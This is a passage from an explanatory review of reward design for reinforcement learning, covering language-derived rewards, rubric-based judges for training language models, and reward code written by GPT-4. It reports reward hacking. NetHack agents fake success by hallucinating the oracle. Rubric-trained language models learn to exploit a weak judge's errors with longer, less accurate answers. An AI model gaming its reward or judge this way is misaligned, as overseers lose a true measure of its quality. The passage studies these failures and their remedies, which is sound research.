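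Whether a dense reward is well tuned also depends on the learning algorithm, as in Booth and colleagues' grid game. McLean and colleagues trained several algorithms on ten tasks at once, using each of the two generations of Meta-World rewards. One algorithm, PaCo, had a success rate of 26.2% with the old rewards and 73.6% with the new ones. McLean and colleagues attribute such differences mainly to scale, since the old reward for picking and placing an object reaches about 1,200 per step, while the new rewards reach at most 10. A later version of the benchmark multiplied the dense reward by 0.01 to help agents learn many tasks together. *Meta-Reinforcement Learning with Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2026) removed this scaling because it was unnecessary for its own algorithm. A method that outperforms Meta-World's dense reward has therefore outperformed only one version of that reward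 in one set-up.

### Later tests on Meta-World

A description would save more work if the reward model could handle tasks missing from its training data. In *Video-Language Critic*, Alakuijala, McLean and colleagues (2024) trained a model on 40 Meta-World tasks and tested it on six others. The training videos included failures, and the training penalised any drop in the score between consecutive frames of a successful video. They added the score to a sparse reward and measured each agent's success rate at the point where the hand-written dense reward would have solved the task, meaning at least 98% success. Agents with the language-derived reward averaged 72%, compared with 41% for agents with only the sparse reward. The model closed a little over half of the gap between the sparse reward and the hand-written one. The researchers had excluded four other unseen tasks that even the hand-written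 reward could not solve.

*ReWiND* (2025) reports a success rate of 79% on eight unseen tasks after only 100,000 steps, nearly twice that of the Video-Language Critic in the same test. But the agents began with a policy trained on 20 other tasks, and the researchers chose test tasks on which that policy already behaved reasonably.

*MARVL* (2026), by Zhou, Chen and colleagues, directly compared language-derived rewards with the hand-written dense reward. The researchers split each instruction into stages and rewarded the agent for getting closer to matching a description and a target image of the current stage. When they added this reward to a sparse reward, the agent did as well as with the dense reward on tasks such as pressing a button and closing a window, and better on pushing an object and opening a door. They collected the target images by hand in the main experiments, but images from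 an image generator also gave competitive results.

In *Rewarding DINO* (March 2026), Krack, Jülg and colleagues instead trained a model to reproduce the hand-written rewards from camera images and a description. Such a model could be useful on a real robot, where the exact object positions that the formulas require are usually unavailable. They used 24 tasks, mostly from Meta-World, and recorded both expert policies and random movements, because an agent's behavior at the start of training is much closer to random than to expert.

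Their model does not learn the value of the reward, only which of two situations has the higher one. If it gives the two situations scores $s_0$ and $s_1$, the training loss is

$$\ell = \log\left(1 + e^{-y(s_0 - s_1)/\tau}\right)$$

where $y$ is 1 if the first situation has the higher hand-written reward and −1 if the second has, and $\tau$ is a constant that the researchers set to 2. When the first situation is better and the model scores it higher by 2, the loss is about 0.31. When the model scores it lower by 2, the loss is about 1.31. Since only the order counts, it makes no difference that one task's rewards run to 10 and another's to 1,200.

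This also avoids a weakness in PixL2R's target, which rises with every frame of a successful video whether or not the robot is making progress. Krack and colleagues give the example of an expert policy that moves away from a drawer before closing it. A model trained on the order of the frames would reward the detour. Their model's scores fell as the arm moved away and were highest when the drawer closed.

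The model put 93% of pairs in the right order on the tasks it had trained on, and rewording the description hardly changed this. Krack and colleagues then trained agents from scratch on eight of those tasks for up to a million steps, using a sparse reward with the model's score as a potential. Sparse rewards alone were enough for a few tasks, such as closing a window. Agents learned most of the others only with the hand-written dense reward or the model's score, and they did not learn the assembly task with any of the rewards. Like the Video-Language Critic and *MARVL*, this experiment added language to a sparse reward, so it doesn't test PixL2R's improvement over a dense one.

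The model had seen the robot open drawers but not close them, and when Krack and colleagues tested it on drawer closing, its accuracy fell to 51%, about chance. They attribute this to the hand-written reward for closing a drawer, which stays near zero until the drawer is almost shut and so provides almost no meaningful way to rank random movements. On expert trajectories, the model's ranking still agreed fairly well with the hand-written one, with a rank correlation of 0.72, compared with 0.94 on familiar tasks. But an untrained agent moves mostly at random, and Krack and colleagues did not test whether one could learn to close the drawer from the model's scores.

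## A language model judges behaviour against a written request

LEARN, PixL2R and most of their successors had to learn from labelled examples what words meant in one game or on one simulated table. A large language model has already learned from a vast amount of text how words such as "fair" and "stubborn" relate to what people do. Kwon, Xie and colleagues (2023) therefore used one as the reward function in *Reward Design with Language Models*. After each episode, they asked OpenAI's GPT-3 whether the agent had behaved as the user wanted. The user's text defines success, so the agent needs no task reward.

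### A yes-or-no question at the end of an episode

In one of their tasks, an agent called Alice negotiates with another agent, Bob, over who gets which books, hats and balls. The prompt (the text that GPT-3 receives) has four parts:

1. a description of the task;
2. the user's objective, given either as a description or as a few example negotiations, each with a "Yes" or "No" and a short reason;
3. an account in words of the episode that has just ended;
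4. a question, such as whether Alice was a versatile negotiator.

The user writes the second part once, before training. A short program then looks for "Yes" or "No" in each of GPT-3's answers and gives the agent a reward of 1 or 0. If it finds neither, the agent skips that episode.

This reward is sparse because it comes only at the end of an episode. Alice can bargain for up to 100 steps and then receives a single number for the whole negotiation, which doesn't show which offers were good or bad. The researchers had first trained the agent to imitate human negotiators, which presumably helped.

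### Tests in three kinds of game

To measure GPT-3's accuracy, Kwon and colleagues invented users whose wishes they could write as exact rules. They kept these rules out of the prompts.

In the Ultimatum Game, one player proposes how to split a sum of money and the other accepts or rejects the split. If the second player rejects it, both get nothing. The agent played the second player on behalf of users with preferences such as rejecting any offer below 30% of the money. In the matrix games, such as the Prisoner's Dilemma, two players each choose between two actions. The prompt for these games included a well-known goal, such as the greatest total payoff. For the negotiation, the prompt contained three examples of a negotiating style.

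The table compares GPT-3 with a simpler source of rewards. In the Ultimatum Game and the negotiation, that source was a small neural network trained on the same examples. In the matrix games, it was GPT-3 without the user's objective.

| Task | Correct rewards, simpler source | Correct rewards, GPT-3 | Agent's accuracy, simpler source | Agent's accuracy, GPT-3 | Agent's accuracy, exact rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
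| Ultimatum Game | 67% | 91% | 67% | 90% | 100% |
| Matrix games | 19% | 61% | 54% | 88% | 100% |
| Negotiation | 50% | 90% | 33% | 80% | 84% |

In the Ultimatum Game, GPT-3's advantage over the small network came from the reasons given with the examples. With ten examples and no reasons, the small network did about as well as GPT-3. With a single example and a reason, GPT-3 remained accurate, but without the reason its accuracy dropped by 32%. The network could not read reasons, so it had less information.

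The matrix games show a limit of relying on what a model already knows. When the goal was the greatest total payoff or equal payoffs, agents always reached it, but they scored only 75% on two subtler goals. One was Rawlsian fairness, which maximises the payoff of the worse-off player, and GPT-3's definition of it was only partly right. When the researchers shuffled the payoffs so that the games no longer matched the textbook versions, the rewards became less accurate for most goals. The researchers suspect that GPT-3 had seen the standard games in its training data.

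Accurate rewards can still be useless for training, as the negotiation task showed with the "versatile" style, which meant never repeating a proposal. The small network gave the correct reward about as often as GPT-3, but it did so by answering "no" 96% of the time, which was usually correct because about 70% of the agent's negotiations at that stage were not versatile. An agent that almost never receives a reward cannot learn what earns one, and the agent trained with this network did much worse than the one trained with GPT-3. The network would have needed hundreds more labelled negotiations to match GPT-3's accuracy across the styles.

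Kwon and colleagues also varied the prompt for the "stubborn" style. Replacing the word with synonyms, including the obscure "froward", lowered accuracy from 97% to 91%. Changing or removing the reasons given in the prompt lowered it to 79%. The user's explanation of a judgement therefore seems to matter more than the choice of adjective.

### Ten people and their negotiators

A pilot study tested the method with ten people, who each chose a negotiating style or made up their own. Four wanted an accommodating style, such as "polite" or "push-over", four wanted a tougher one, such as "stubborn" or "ambitious", and two wanted "versatile".

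Each user read ten negotiations, picked three, and marked whether Alice had shown the chosen style in each, explaining why. The researchers trained one agent with these answers and another with the "Yes" and "No" labels swapped. The users then rated how well each agent matched their style in ten new negotiations, on a scale from 1 to 5. The agent trained with the original labels averaged 3.72 and the one trained with swapped labels averaged 1.56, a significant difference (p < 0.001).

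The users never saw a definition of any style, so the agents had learned something from their examples. But an agent trained to do the opposite is a weak comparison. The study did not include a negotiator with no particular style, which might have scored 3 with someone who wanted politeness. The users also had an easier task than describing a style such as stubbornness from scratch, because they could recognise it in ready-made negotiations. These came from an agent that the researchers had trained to maximise its own points.

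### Turning comparisons into a dense reward

In a long task, an agent learns little if the language model judges its behaviour only once per episode. Researchers can instead have the language model compare many pairs of situations, then train a separate reward model on its choices. The reward model can score any situation, including new ones, so the agent gets a reward at every step without a call to the language model each time.

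The standard link between rewards and choices is the Bradley–Terry model, from 1952. If $r(a)$ and $r(b)$ are the rewards of two situations, the probability that the judge prefers $a$ is

$$P(a \succ b) = \frac{e^{r(a)}}{e^{r(a)} + e^{r(b)}}$$

With rewards of 2 and 1, this probability is about 0.73, and with equal rewards it is 0.5. Training minimises $-\log P$ for the choices the judge made, which raises the reward of preferred situations relative to the others. Krack and colleagues' loss for pairs of robot images has the same form, with the difference in rewards divided by $\tau$.

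Only the difference between rewards matters, so adding 5 to every reward would fit the comparisons equally well. But it could change what the agent learns to do, because if each step earned at least 5, a long episode would earn more than a short one almost regardless of what happened in it.

*Motif* (Klissarov, D'Oro and colleagues, 2023) used comparisons made by Llama 2, a language model from Meta, to train agents for NetHack, a game in which the player explores a dungeon, fights monsters and collects objects. On 10% to 20% of screens, the game displays a message such as "The door opens." For each of 500,000 pairs of screens, the researchers asked Llama 2 which message showed better play. Their prompt mentioned killing monsters, collecting gold and going downstairs.

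Rating messages one at a time can cause the same fault as in the pacing robot, because an agent can produce the same good message repeatedly. Klissarov and colleagues therefore divided each reward by the cube of the number of times the message had already appeared in the episode. They also set the lower half of the rewards to zero to reduce noise. Without the division, agents got stuck in endless loops, pursuing armour and weapons that their controls did not let them use.

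### NetHack with and without the task reward

NetHack's own score is a relatively dense task reward. Agents trained only with the language-derived reward scored higher than agents trained on the score itself, and agents trained with both scored higher still. The agents trained on the score descended quickly into the dungeon, where the monsters were too strong for them. Those trained only with the language-derived reward killed more monsters and survived longer.

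Some of this caution may come from how the rewards are calculated. Once the lower half is set to zero, hardly any rewards are negative, so an agent collects more by surviving longer. But a control that gave every message the same reward was not competitive, so Llama 2's preferences must have contributed a good deal. The LEARN and PixL2R experiments lacked this kind of check.

The difference was larger when the task reward was sparse. Agents trained only on a reward for reaching the third or fourth level of the dungeon never succeeded. Agents trained only on the language-derived reward made significant progress, and agents trained on both rewards made more. On the easier task of reaching the second level, Motif's agents learned faster than the others but in the end performed worse than agents given a standard novelty bonus.

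"Without the task reward" needs qualifying, because the screens that Llama 2 compared came from agents trained for up to a billion steps on the game's score. The method still worked nearly as well when the researchers left out screens from the better episodes, or from both the best and the worst, so it seems to need neither skilled play nor great variety. It failed only when they cut the collection to a few tens of thousands of pairs.

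One task rewarded agents for finding the oracle, a character deep in the dungeon. Agents with both rewards succeeded in about 30% of episodes, yet they almost never left the first level. They waited for a particular monster, killed it and ate its corpse, which makes the player hallucinate. Other monsters then appear in random forms, and when one appeared as the oracle, the program that checked for success counted the task as complete.

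This is reward hacking, in which an agent gains high reward through behaviour the designer did not want. The faulty rule was in the expert's task reward, but agents trained on that reward alone never found the trick. The agents that found it had learned from the language-derived reward to survive long enough to use it. With a reworded prompt that meant nearly the same, the agents went down and looked for the real oracle, a change nobody could have predicted from reading the two prompts.

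The wording had more predictable effects for broader goals. Compared with a prompt that gave no goal, asking the model to prefer agents that maximise their gold led to 106% more gold, and asking it to prefer combat led to 150% more kills. Asking it to prefer going down the dungeon led to only 17% more descents.

### Comparing images of a robot's work

A robot folding a cloth doesn't produce text captions as NetHack does. Wang, Sun and colleagues (*RL-VLM-F*, 2024) gave pairs of images to a vision-language model, which can relate images to text, along with a one-line goal such as "minimize the distance between the cube and the hole". The model described how well each image met the goal, then chose the better one or gave no preference. The images came from the agent's own attempts, and the researchers updated the reward model as the agent improved.

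Wang and colleagues tested seven simulated tasks, including three from Meta-World and three with cloth, rope or water. The language-derived reward replaced the task reward entirely. For reference, they trained other agents on comparisons that a program made using the hand-written reward. The vision-language model's comparisons led to results at least as good on every task except folding cloth, and better on sweeping a cube into a hole. They suspect this is because the hand-written reward also gives credit for grasping the cube, which the sweeping task does not require.

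No agent trained directly on the hand-written reward, so this doesn't show that comparisons work better than a dense reward. Comparisons discard how much better one situation is than another, which may have weakened the reference.

On all seven tasks, comparisons also worked better than asking the same model to score each image from 0 to 1. On the drawer-opening task, most scores were 0, and a reward model fitted to them gave 0 at every step. However, *Enhancing Rating-Based Reinforcement Learning to Effectively Leverage Feedback from Large Vision-Language Models* (2025) reports that separate ratings can be more effective than comparisons, so the poor results may come from how researchers collect and use scores.

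The model made many mistakes in its comparisons, but it was right more often than wrong on every task and did best when the two images showed very different amounts of progress. The fitted reward was noisy along a successful trajectory but usually highest near the end, which was enough for the agents to learn.

### Written criteria for training language models

Since 2025, researchers have used written requests in much the same way to train language models. The agent is a language model, an episode is one answer, and a second language model judges that answer. A program can check the final result of a maths problem but usually can't check medical advice, so for medical questions researchers write a rubric, a list of criteria for a good answer to that question.

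Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, had a language model write about seven or eight criteria per question, based on a reference answer. Each criterion has a label that sets its weight $w_j$: 1.0 if it is essential, 0.7 if important, 0.3 if optional and 0.9 if it concerns a pitfall to avoid. The judge decides whether the answer meets each criterion ($c_j = 1$) or not ($c_j = 0$), and the reward is the weighted share:

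$$R = \frac{\sum_j w_j c_j}{\sum_j w_j}$$

One question asks how much sodium bicarbonate a patient with severe acidosis should receive in the first four hours. The standard formula gives 780 units, but the reference answer recommends about 150 because correcting the acidosis too fast is dangerous. The rubric has two essential criteria (the formula and the recommended dose), three important ones, one optional one and one pitfall, and their weights total 5.3. An answer that met every criterion except the recommended dose would score 4.3/5.3, or 0.81, without answering the question.

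In a second version, the judge reads the whole rubric and gives one score from 1 to 10. Gunjal and colleagues trained a small model this way and tested it on 1,000 conversations from HealthBench, a medical benchmark with criteria written by physicians. It scored 35.9%, compared with 23.9% for a model trained with a single overall score and no rubric. Much of that gain may come from the reference answers. A model trained with a judge that saw the reference answer but no rubric scored 31.7%, and one trained with rubrics written without a reference answer scored 32.0%.

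The HealthBench scores may also be inflated, because GPT-4o-mini, a cheap OpenAI model, both provided the rewards in training and graded the answers. A model that had learned to exploit GPT-4o-mini's errors would have scored higher than its answers deserved. A multiple-choice science test, which does not need a language model as judge, showed a smaller relative gain of up to 7%.

Rubrics can also supplement a task reward. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026) describes how researchers have combined them with automatic checks in maths, where faulty reasoning can lead to the right answer.

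### How trained models gamed their judges

Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, measured how much of the apparent progress is real. They trained with GPT-4o-mini as the judge and had three much stronger models check its decisions. Every 25 training steps, they looked at the criteria GPT-4o-mini had newly credited. The share that all three stronger models rejected rose during training from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science.

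The errors were mostly simple. The judge credited an answer that met only part of a criterion, read something into the answer, or accepted one that addressed the right topic without making the right claim. On the bicarbonate question, for example, the judge might accept any cautious remark about dosage as a recommendation of 150 units.

A better judge, GPT-OSS-120B, helped a great deal. The rejected share in medicine stayed between 15% and 21% and did not grow. But the rubrics still left gaps. According to *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026), the judge with a rubric chose the trained model's answers on 85.8% of prompts, while judges without one chose the untrained model's answers on 78.4%. About 90% of the rubrics' weight was on statements that an answer should include. The trained model included more of them, and its answers became longer, less accurate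 and worse overall.

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) explains this by how easy each behaviour is to learn. If a reminder to drink water earns as much reward as a correct decision about whether a patient needs urgent care, a model is likely to learn the reminder first. *MetaRubric* (2026) found judges that gave high scores for empty assurances and generic safety advice even when the required content was missing.

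A simple formula from *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) separates the harmless errors from the harmful ones. The judge's score $J$ is the true quality of the answer plus a bias $B$ and random noise $\epsilon$:

$$J = r_{\text{true}} + B + \epsilon$$

A bias towards long answers rewards length every time, whereas random noise doesn't consistently reward any kind of answer. Training can therefore raise $J$ by raising $B$ while true quality stays the same or falls. This may also be why consistently misreading "jump" hurt LEARN more than random noise did.

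One remedy is to remove some of the criteria at random at each training step, so that the target keeps changing. *Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) tested this by removing 30% or 50% of them. When all the criteria were kept, a stronger judge's scores on science questions peaked early and then fell by 21.5 points, while the training judge's scores kept rising. With half the criteria removed, the stronger judge's scores still fell by 16.4 points. *RubricArmor* (2026) instead proposes repairing faulty criteria before training.

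### What a non-expert would need

Before a model can judge behaviour, someone has to convert that behaviour into a form the model can process. For the negotiation task, Kwon and colleagues wrote a separate program that turned each episode into text. Images avoid this step only if they show what the user cares about, and a single image doesn't show how fast a robot moved. Wang and colleagues made the robot arm transparent in their Meta-World images so that the model would focus on the object. This is easy in a simulator but requires extra image processing with a real camera.

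The language model must also give accurate answers about the subject it judges. Klissarov and colleagues asked candidate models about NetHack before choosing one, and an older model, FLAN-T5, wrongly described it as a first-person shooter. Wang and colleagues used Google's Gemini-Pro for six tasks but switched to GPT-4V for folding cloth because Gemini-Pro did badly at it. Newer models would probably avoid both mistakes. Still, these researchers checked the models' answers against hand-written rewards, which a non-expert with a new task would not have.

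In medicine, the user may not know what a good answer contains. Gunjal and colleagues found that rubrics generated from reference answers worked about as well as rubrics written by people, so a model can write the criteria if an expert provides the answer.

Stronger judges make fewer errors but cost more. In Yang and colleagues' experiments, the stronger judge cost at least 20 times as much per word as the one used for training, so the researchers could afford it only for occasional checks. Mahmoud and colleagues found a warning sign that needs no second judge. They had the trained model write answers with the rubric in view, then compared how probable the model made those answers with and without the rubric. When the gap between the two stopped closing, real quality had usually stopped improving, even though the training judge's scores were still rising.

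## A language model writes the reward as program code

A language model can write the reward function once, as a program, before training starts. The program then calculates a reward at every step without the model, whereas a model that judges behaviour has to answer many questions. Klissarov and colleagues needed 500,000 answers for NetHack. A programmer can also read and correct the program. However, the program needs named quantities to calculate with, such as the position of a gripper or the angle of a tap, and it can reward only what those quantities measure.

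Three systems used OpenAI's GPT-4 to write rewards as code in 2023. In one, GPT-4 only set targets for reward terms that the researchers had written. In the other two, it wrote the whole reward function.

### Setting targets for ready-made terms

Yu, Gileadi and colleagues (2023), in *Language to Rewards for Robotic Skill Synthesis*, used two simulated robots, one with four legs and the other an arm with a five-fingered hand. For each robot they wrote a set of reward terms. Each term measures the gap $r_i$ between some quantity and its target, and the reward is minus the weighted sum of the squared gaps:

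$$R = -\sum_i w_i\, r_i^2$$

If the robot's target torso height is 0.65 metres and its current height is 0.3, the gap is 0.35. With a weight of 1, this term contributes about −0.12 to the reward, and it rises to zero as the robot stands up.

GPT-4 translates a command into targets in two steps. The first prompt contains a template in ordinary English, with blanks for details such as the height and tilt of the torso, the direction of travel and the position of each foot. It also includes facts about the robot, such as the height of its torso when it stands on two legs (about 0.65 metres). GPT-4 fills in the blanks for a command such as "Make the robot stand upright on two back feet like a human". A second prompt lists the functions that set the targets, and GPT-4 turns the completed template into calls to those functions.

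Without any further training, a planner searches in simulation for the movements that earn the most reward over a short period ahead, starts to carry them out, and keeps replanning as the robot moves. A user can therefore see the effect of a new sentence almost immediately, whereas a new policy can take hours to train. But the planner needs a simulation of the robot and its surroundings whenever the robot is running.

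Yu and colleagues tested 17 tasks, including rolling over, lifting two objects at once and turning on a tap. GPT-4 wrote ten reward programs for each task, and the planner ran every program 50 times. The system reliably solved 90% of the tasks. A baseline in which GPT-4 combined ready-made movements, such as walking or closing the hand, solved 50%.

The template was important because, without it, GPT-4 often wrote a reward for opening a drawer that had a term for the drawer but none for moving the hand to the handle. A planner that looks only a short way ahead gets no guidance from such a reward until the hand happens to reach the drawer, which is the usual problem with sparse rewards.

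The researchers did not compare GPT-4's rewards with rewards written by an expert for the same tasks. They did try the system on a real arm, which pushed and grasped objects, but they had to add a term that penalised fast movements because the planner had found manoeuvres the hardware could not perform.

### Writing the whole function

In Yu and colleagues' system, the reward cannot change partway through a task. *Text2Reward* (Xie, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) removes this limit by having GPT-4 write a complete function, with conditions such as "if the robot has grasped the cube". The prompt contains the instruction and a set of expert-written Python classes that describe the environment. These classes list quantities, such as the position of each cube, and functions, such as a check for whether the gripper is holding something.

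The prompt also gives general advice, for example that rewards for handling objects usually include the distance between the gripper and the object, and that a staged reward can make training more stable. In some runs it includes a verified reward function for the most similar other task as a worked example. If the program crashes, GPT-4 receives the error message and tries again. This reduced the share of programs with errors from 10% to almost zero. An agent then learns from the reward by ordinary reinforcement learning.

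For the task of lifting a cube by 0.2 metres, with one worked example in the prompt, GPT-4 wrote a function that does the following (the names here are simplified):

```
if height_gained >= 0.2 and robot_is_still:
    return 5
reward = 1 - tanh(5 * distance_to_cube)
if cube_is_grasped:
    reward += 1
    reward += 1 - tanh(5 * height_still_to_go)
return reward
```

The function $\tanh$ is 0 at 0 and levels off at 1 for large numbers. The distance term is therefore close to 0 when the gripper is far away, 0.54 at 10 centimetres and 1 at the cube. Grasping the cube adds 1. The height term adds 0.24 while the cube is on the table and 1 when it reaches the target height. An agent that holds the cube just below the target earns almost 3 per step, and one that has finished the task earns 5.

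These numbers work for episodes of a fixed length, where the agent keeps earning 5 at every remaining step. If the episode ended as soon as the cube was high enough, the agent could earn more by holding the cube just below the target for 3 per step, which is the same fault as in the pacing robot. So whether a generated reward is correct can depend on a setting outside the code.

The benchmark's own expert-written reward for this task has the same structure with different numbers:

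| Term | GPT-4 | Expert |
|---|---|---|
| Task completed | 5 | 2.25 |
| Gripper near the cube | 1 − tanh(5 × distance) | 1 − tanh(5 × distance) |
| Cube grasped | 1 | 0.25 |
| Cube lifted, if grasped | 1 − tanh(5 × height still to go) | height gained ÷ 0.2, at most 1 |

GPT-4 probably copied its numbers from the worked example. Its reward for lifting a cube gives 5 for completion and 1 for a grasp, as does the expert's reward for moving a cube to a goal position. Conversely, GPT-4's reward for moving the cube uses 2.25 and 0.25, the expert's numbers for lifting. Xie and colleagues suggest that such differences in weights show that language models can tune a reward, but copying is a simpler explanation. Without an example, GPT-4's function for lifting the cube just added all the terms together, and functions of this kind generally led to worse results.

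Xie and colleagues tested generated rewards on 17 robot-arm tasks, seven from the ManiSkill2 benchmark and ten from Meta-World. On 13 of them, agents trained on a generated reward roughly matched or beat agents trained on the expert's dense reward in learning speed and success rate. The Meta-World results are stronger evidence because the prompts for those tasks contained no worked examples for the model to copy. The researchers also chose the learning algorithm's settings to suit the expert's rewards, which should have favoured the expert.

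In six more tasks, simulated robots learned movements such as a backflip, for which no expert-written reward existed. The researchers watched videos of 100 attempts at each task and judged between 94 and 100 of them successful.

### Searching through hundreds of reward functions

Text2Reward revises a reward only when a person comments on the result. *Eureka*, by Ma, Liang and colleagues (2023), revises it automatically. The prompt contains a task description, some general tips and the part of the simulator's source code that calculates what the agent observes. GPT-4 has to return the total reward and also each of its terms separately. The search then runs as follows:

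1. GPT-4 writes 16 reward functions.
2. An agent trains with each function that runs without errors.
3. A fitness function scores each trained policy by how well it does the task.
4. The best reward function goes into the next prompt, along with a record of how each of its terms, and the fitness score, changed during training.
5. GPT-4 writes 16 revised versions, and the cycle repeats.

The researchers ran five searches per task, each lasting five rounds, which produced 400 reward functions per task. Each function had its own training run unless its code crashed. One search took less than a day on a machine with eight A100 graphics processors.

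The fitness function is an expert-written measure of success, such as the speed of a running robot or whether an object has reached its target. It is often sparse, and it shows that a reward failed but not why. The record in step 4 is meant to show why. The prompt gives rules for interpreting this record. If a term hardly changed during training, the agent could not improve it as written, so GPT-4 should rescale, rewrite or drop it. If one term is much larger than the others, GPT-4 should scale it down. When the researchers gave GPT-4 only the fitness score, without the record of the terms, the average result on nine of the tasks fell by 28.6%.

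One published example is a reward for turning an object in a robot's hand. An early version added the distance between the object and the nearest fingertip as a positive term, so the agent earned more reward by keeping its fingers away. A revision replaced that term with $e^{-10d}$, which is 1 when the distance $d$ is zero and falls to 0.37 at 10 centimetres.

Another revision added a penalty for turning the object faster than a threshold, but the penalty is largest just above the threshold and close to zero at high speeds. The search keeps a reward function if the resulting policy scores well, without checking whether each term makes sense.

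### Eureka against the experts

Ma and colleagues tested 29 tasks with ten kinds of simulated robot. Twenty required two robot hands, for example to throw an object from one to the other or to unscrew a bottle cap. The team compared the generated rewards with the dense rewards written by the benchmarks' developers.

The Eureka paper reports that Eureka outperformed the experts on 83% of the tasks. In the detailed results, it matched or exceeded them on 15 of the 20 two-handed tasks and on all nine others. That is 24 of 29 tasks, or 83%, so the reported figure seems to include ties.

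They also report an average improvement of 52%, based on a score that compares three agents:

$$\text{score} = \frac{\text{Eureka} - \text{sparse}}{|\text{expert} - \text{sparse}|}$$

Here "sparse" is the result of training directly on the fitness function. If an agent trained that way runs at 2 metres per second, one trained with the expert's reward runs at 6, and one trained with Eureka's reward runs at 8, the score is (8 − 2)/(6 − 2) = 1.5, an improvement of 50%. The researchers limited each task's score to between 0 and 3 so that a few extreme results could not dominate the average.

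The comparison favours Eureka in that the fitness function that selected its rewards also measured the final result, and the reported results come from the best of five searches. Experts also tune rewards by trial and error, but few have the resources for 400 training runs per task. However, the experts had the advantage that the learning algorithm's settings had been tuned for their rewards.

GPT-4's first reward functions were mostly worse than the experts', and it wrote better ones only in later rounds. The advantage therefore came largely from the search, and not only from the number of functions tried, since two rounds of 16 gave better results than 32 first attempts.

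On the two-handed tasks, the generated rewards also led to faster learning on average than the sparse success measure or the expert's dense reward. This result is stronger than those of the Video-Language Critic and *Rewarding DINO*, which used language only to improve on a sparse reward. But Eureka got information about the task from the fitness function as well as the description.

The search could also start from an expert's reward. On every task where the researchers tried this, the result was better than both the expert's reward and the one Eureka produced without it. Ma and colleagues suggest that people usually know which quantities matter but are worse at combining them into a reward. That fits the grid game of Booth and colleagues, where participants were given the relevant quantities but still chose the wrong numbers.

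Ma and colleagues also adapted Yu and colleagues' method to reinforcement learning, taking its ready-made reward terms from the experts' rewards where possible. The adapted method performed about as well as Ma and colleagues' own on simple tasks, such as balancing a pole, but much worse on complex ones. The terms might have worked better with the planner that Yu and colleagues designed their method for.

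### Corrections in words

All three systems let a user watch the behaviour and comment on it. In the published examples, the researchers wrote the comments themselves.

Yu and colleagues got the four-legged robot to stand on its hind legs and then asked for a moonwalk. GPT-4's first attempt was wrong, but it corrected the targets after they explained that the robot should walk backwards while its feet swing as if it were walking forwards. In another example, they wanted the robot hand to put an apple in a drawer. The reward could not represent the sequence of stages, so the user had to keep track of them and give four commands: open the drawer, put the apple in, let go, and close the drawer.

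Xie and colleagues' instruction for a four-legged robot to lie down did not specify which way up it should be, and a single comment resolved this. Their more detailed example is stacking one cube on another. GPT-4's first reward gave 5 once the upper cube was in place, at rest and no longer in the gripper. The robot stacked the cube but did not let go, probably because it already earned about 3 per step by holding the cube in place and would lose 2 of these if it let go and the cube wobbled.

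The researchers commented that the robot should release the cube after stacking it. The revised code gave a reward of 5 when the cube was at rest in the right place and another 5 once the gripper had let go. The robot then succeeded some of the time, and a second comment asked for a denser reward to make it more reliable. When the prompt for the first reward included a worked example, the success rate rose from zero to almost 100% over the two rounds of comments. The comments helped less without the example.

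Anyone who had watched the video could say "The robot should release the cube," but asking for a denser reward requires knowing what a dense reward is.

Ma and colleagues used comments for a quality that their fitness function ignored. The fitness function for a humanoid robot measured only its speed, so they replaced the automatic feedback with everyday remarks about how it should run. Twenty students who had not worked on the project then compared videos of the two runners. A large majority preferred the one trained with comments, although it was slower. (Rewards for a preferred manner of working are the subject of a later section.)

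### What the experts supplied

These systems need much less from an expert than a finished reward function, but they still need a good deal:

| System | In words | From an expert |
|---|---|---|
| Language to Rewards | A command and corrections | A template and reward terms for each type of robot, and a simulator for the planner |
| Text2Reward | An instruction and comments on videos | Python classes for the environment, general advice, sometimes a worked example, and a simulator |
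| Eureka | A task description, and optionally comments | Source code with named variables, a fitness function, and a fast simulator |

Even the natural-language descriptions often came from people with technical knowledge. Text2Reward's instruction for turning on a tap defines the task as finished when the handle's "qpos", a variable in the simulator, exceeds its target. In Eureka's prompt, the description of throwing an object between two hands includes the requirement that the object stay in the air on the way, which hints at how to do the task.

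Some of Eureka's task descriptions, which come from the benchmark, are also wrong. The one for "DoorOpenInward" describes closing an open door, and the one for "DoorCloseInward" describes opening a closed door. A search guided by a fitness function can recover from such mistakes, because rewards for the wrong behaviour score badly. For the same reason, good results on these tasks are weak evidence that GPT-4 understood the descriptions.

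The fitness function is the hardest of these items for a non-expert to provide. *Leveraging LLMs for reward function design in reinforcement learning control tasks* (Cardenoso and Caarls, 2025) proposes LEARN-Opt (unrelated to LEARN, the system for Montezuma's Revenge), a method that does not require one. The user describes the system to be controlled and the task's objective in ordinary language, and supplies no source code. A language model writes candidate rewards, and an agent trains with each. Language models then use the two descriptions to define measures of success, apply these measures to the recorded behaviour, and rank the candidates.

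Cardenoso and Caarls report results comparable to Eureka's or better. They found that the average candidate reward fails, so the system needs several runs to find a good one. They also found that cheap language models can find rewards as good as those from larger models if they get enough attempts.

LEARN-Opt removes the need for an expert's work, but it also removes the expert's check. If the language model misunderstands the objective, it can make the same mistake in both the reward and the measure of success, and the search will then favour rewards that produce the wrong behaviour. The user would have to watch the agent to notice this. The user also needs some technical knowledge to describe the system, because the reward still has to be calculated from particular quantities. The next section covers recurring faults in generated code and ways to repair them.

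### Reward machines for tasks with several stages

Many tasks, like putting an apple in a drawer, consist of steps in a fixed order. A reward machine tracks these steps. It has a finite set of states, each representing a stage of the task, and rules that specify which events move it from one state to another and what reward the agent gets for each transition. A separate piece of code, the labelling function, checks at each time step whether one of these events has occurred.

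Suppose an agent has to fetch a key, unlock a door and reach a goal behind it. A reward machine for this task could look like this:

| State | Event | Next state | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| $u_0$: no key yet | The agent picks up the key | $u_1$ | 1 |
| $u_1$: has the key | The door opens | $u_2$ | 1 |
| $u_2$: door open | The agent reaches the goal | Finished | 1 |

Suppose an untrained agent finds the key in one episode out of ten, opens the door in a tenth of those, and reaches the goal in a tenth of those. With a reward only for the goal, it would receive its first reward after about 1,000 episodes. The reward machine also rewards finding the key, so the first reward comes after about ten. Once the agent has learned to fetch the key every time, it opens the door in about one episode out of ten, and once it has learned to do that every time, it reaches the goal about as often.

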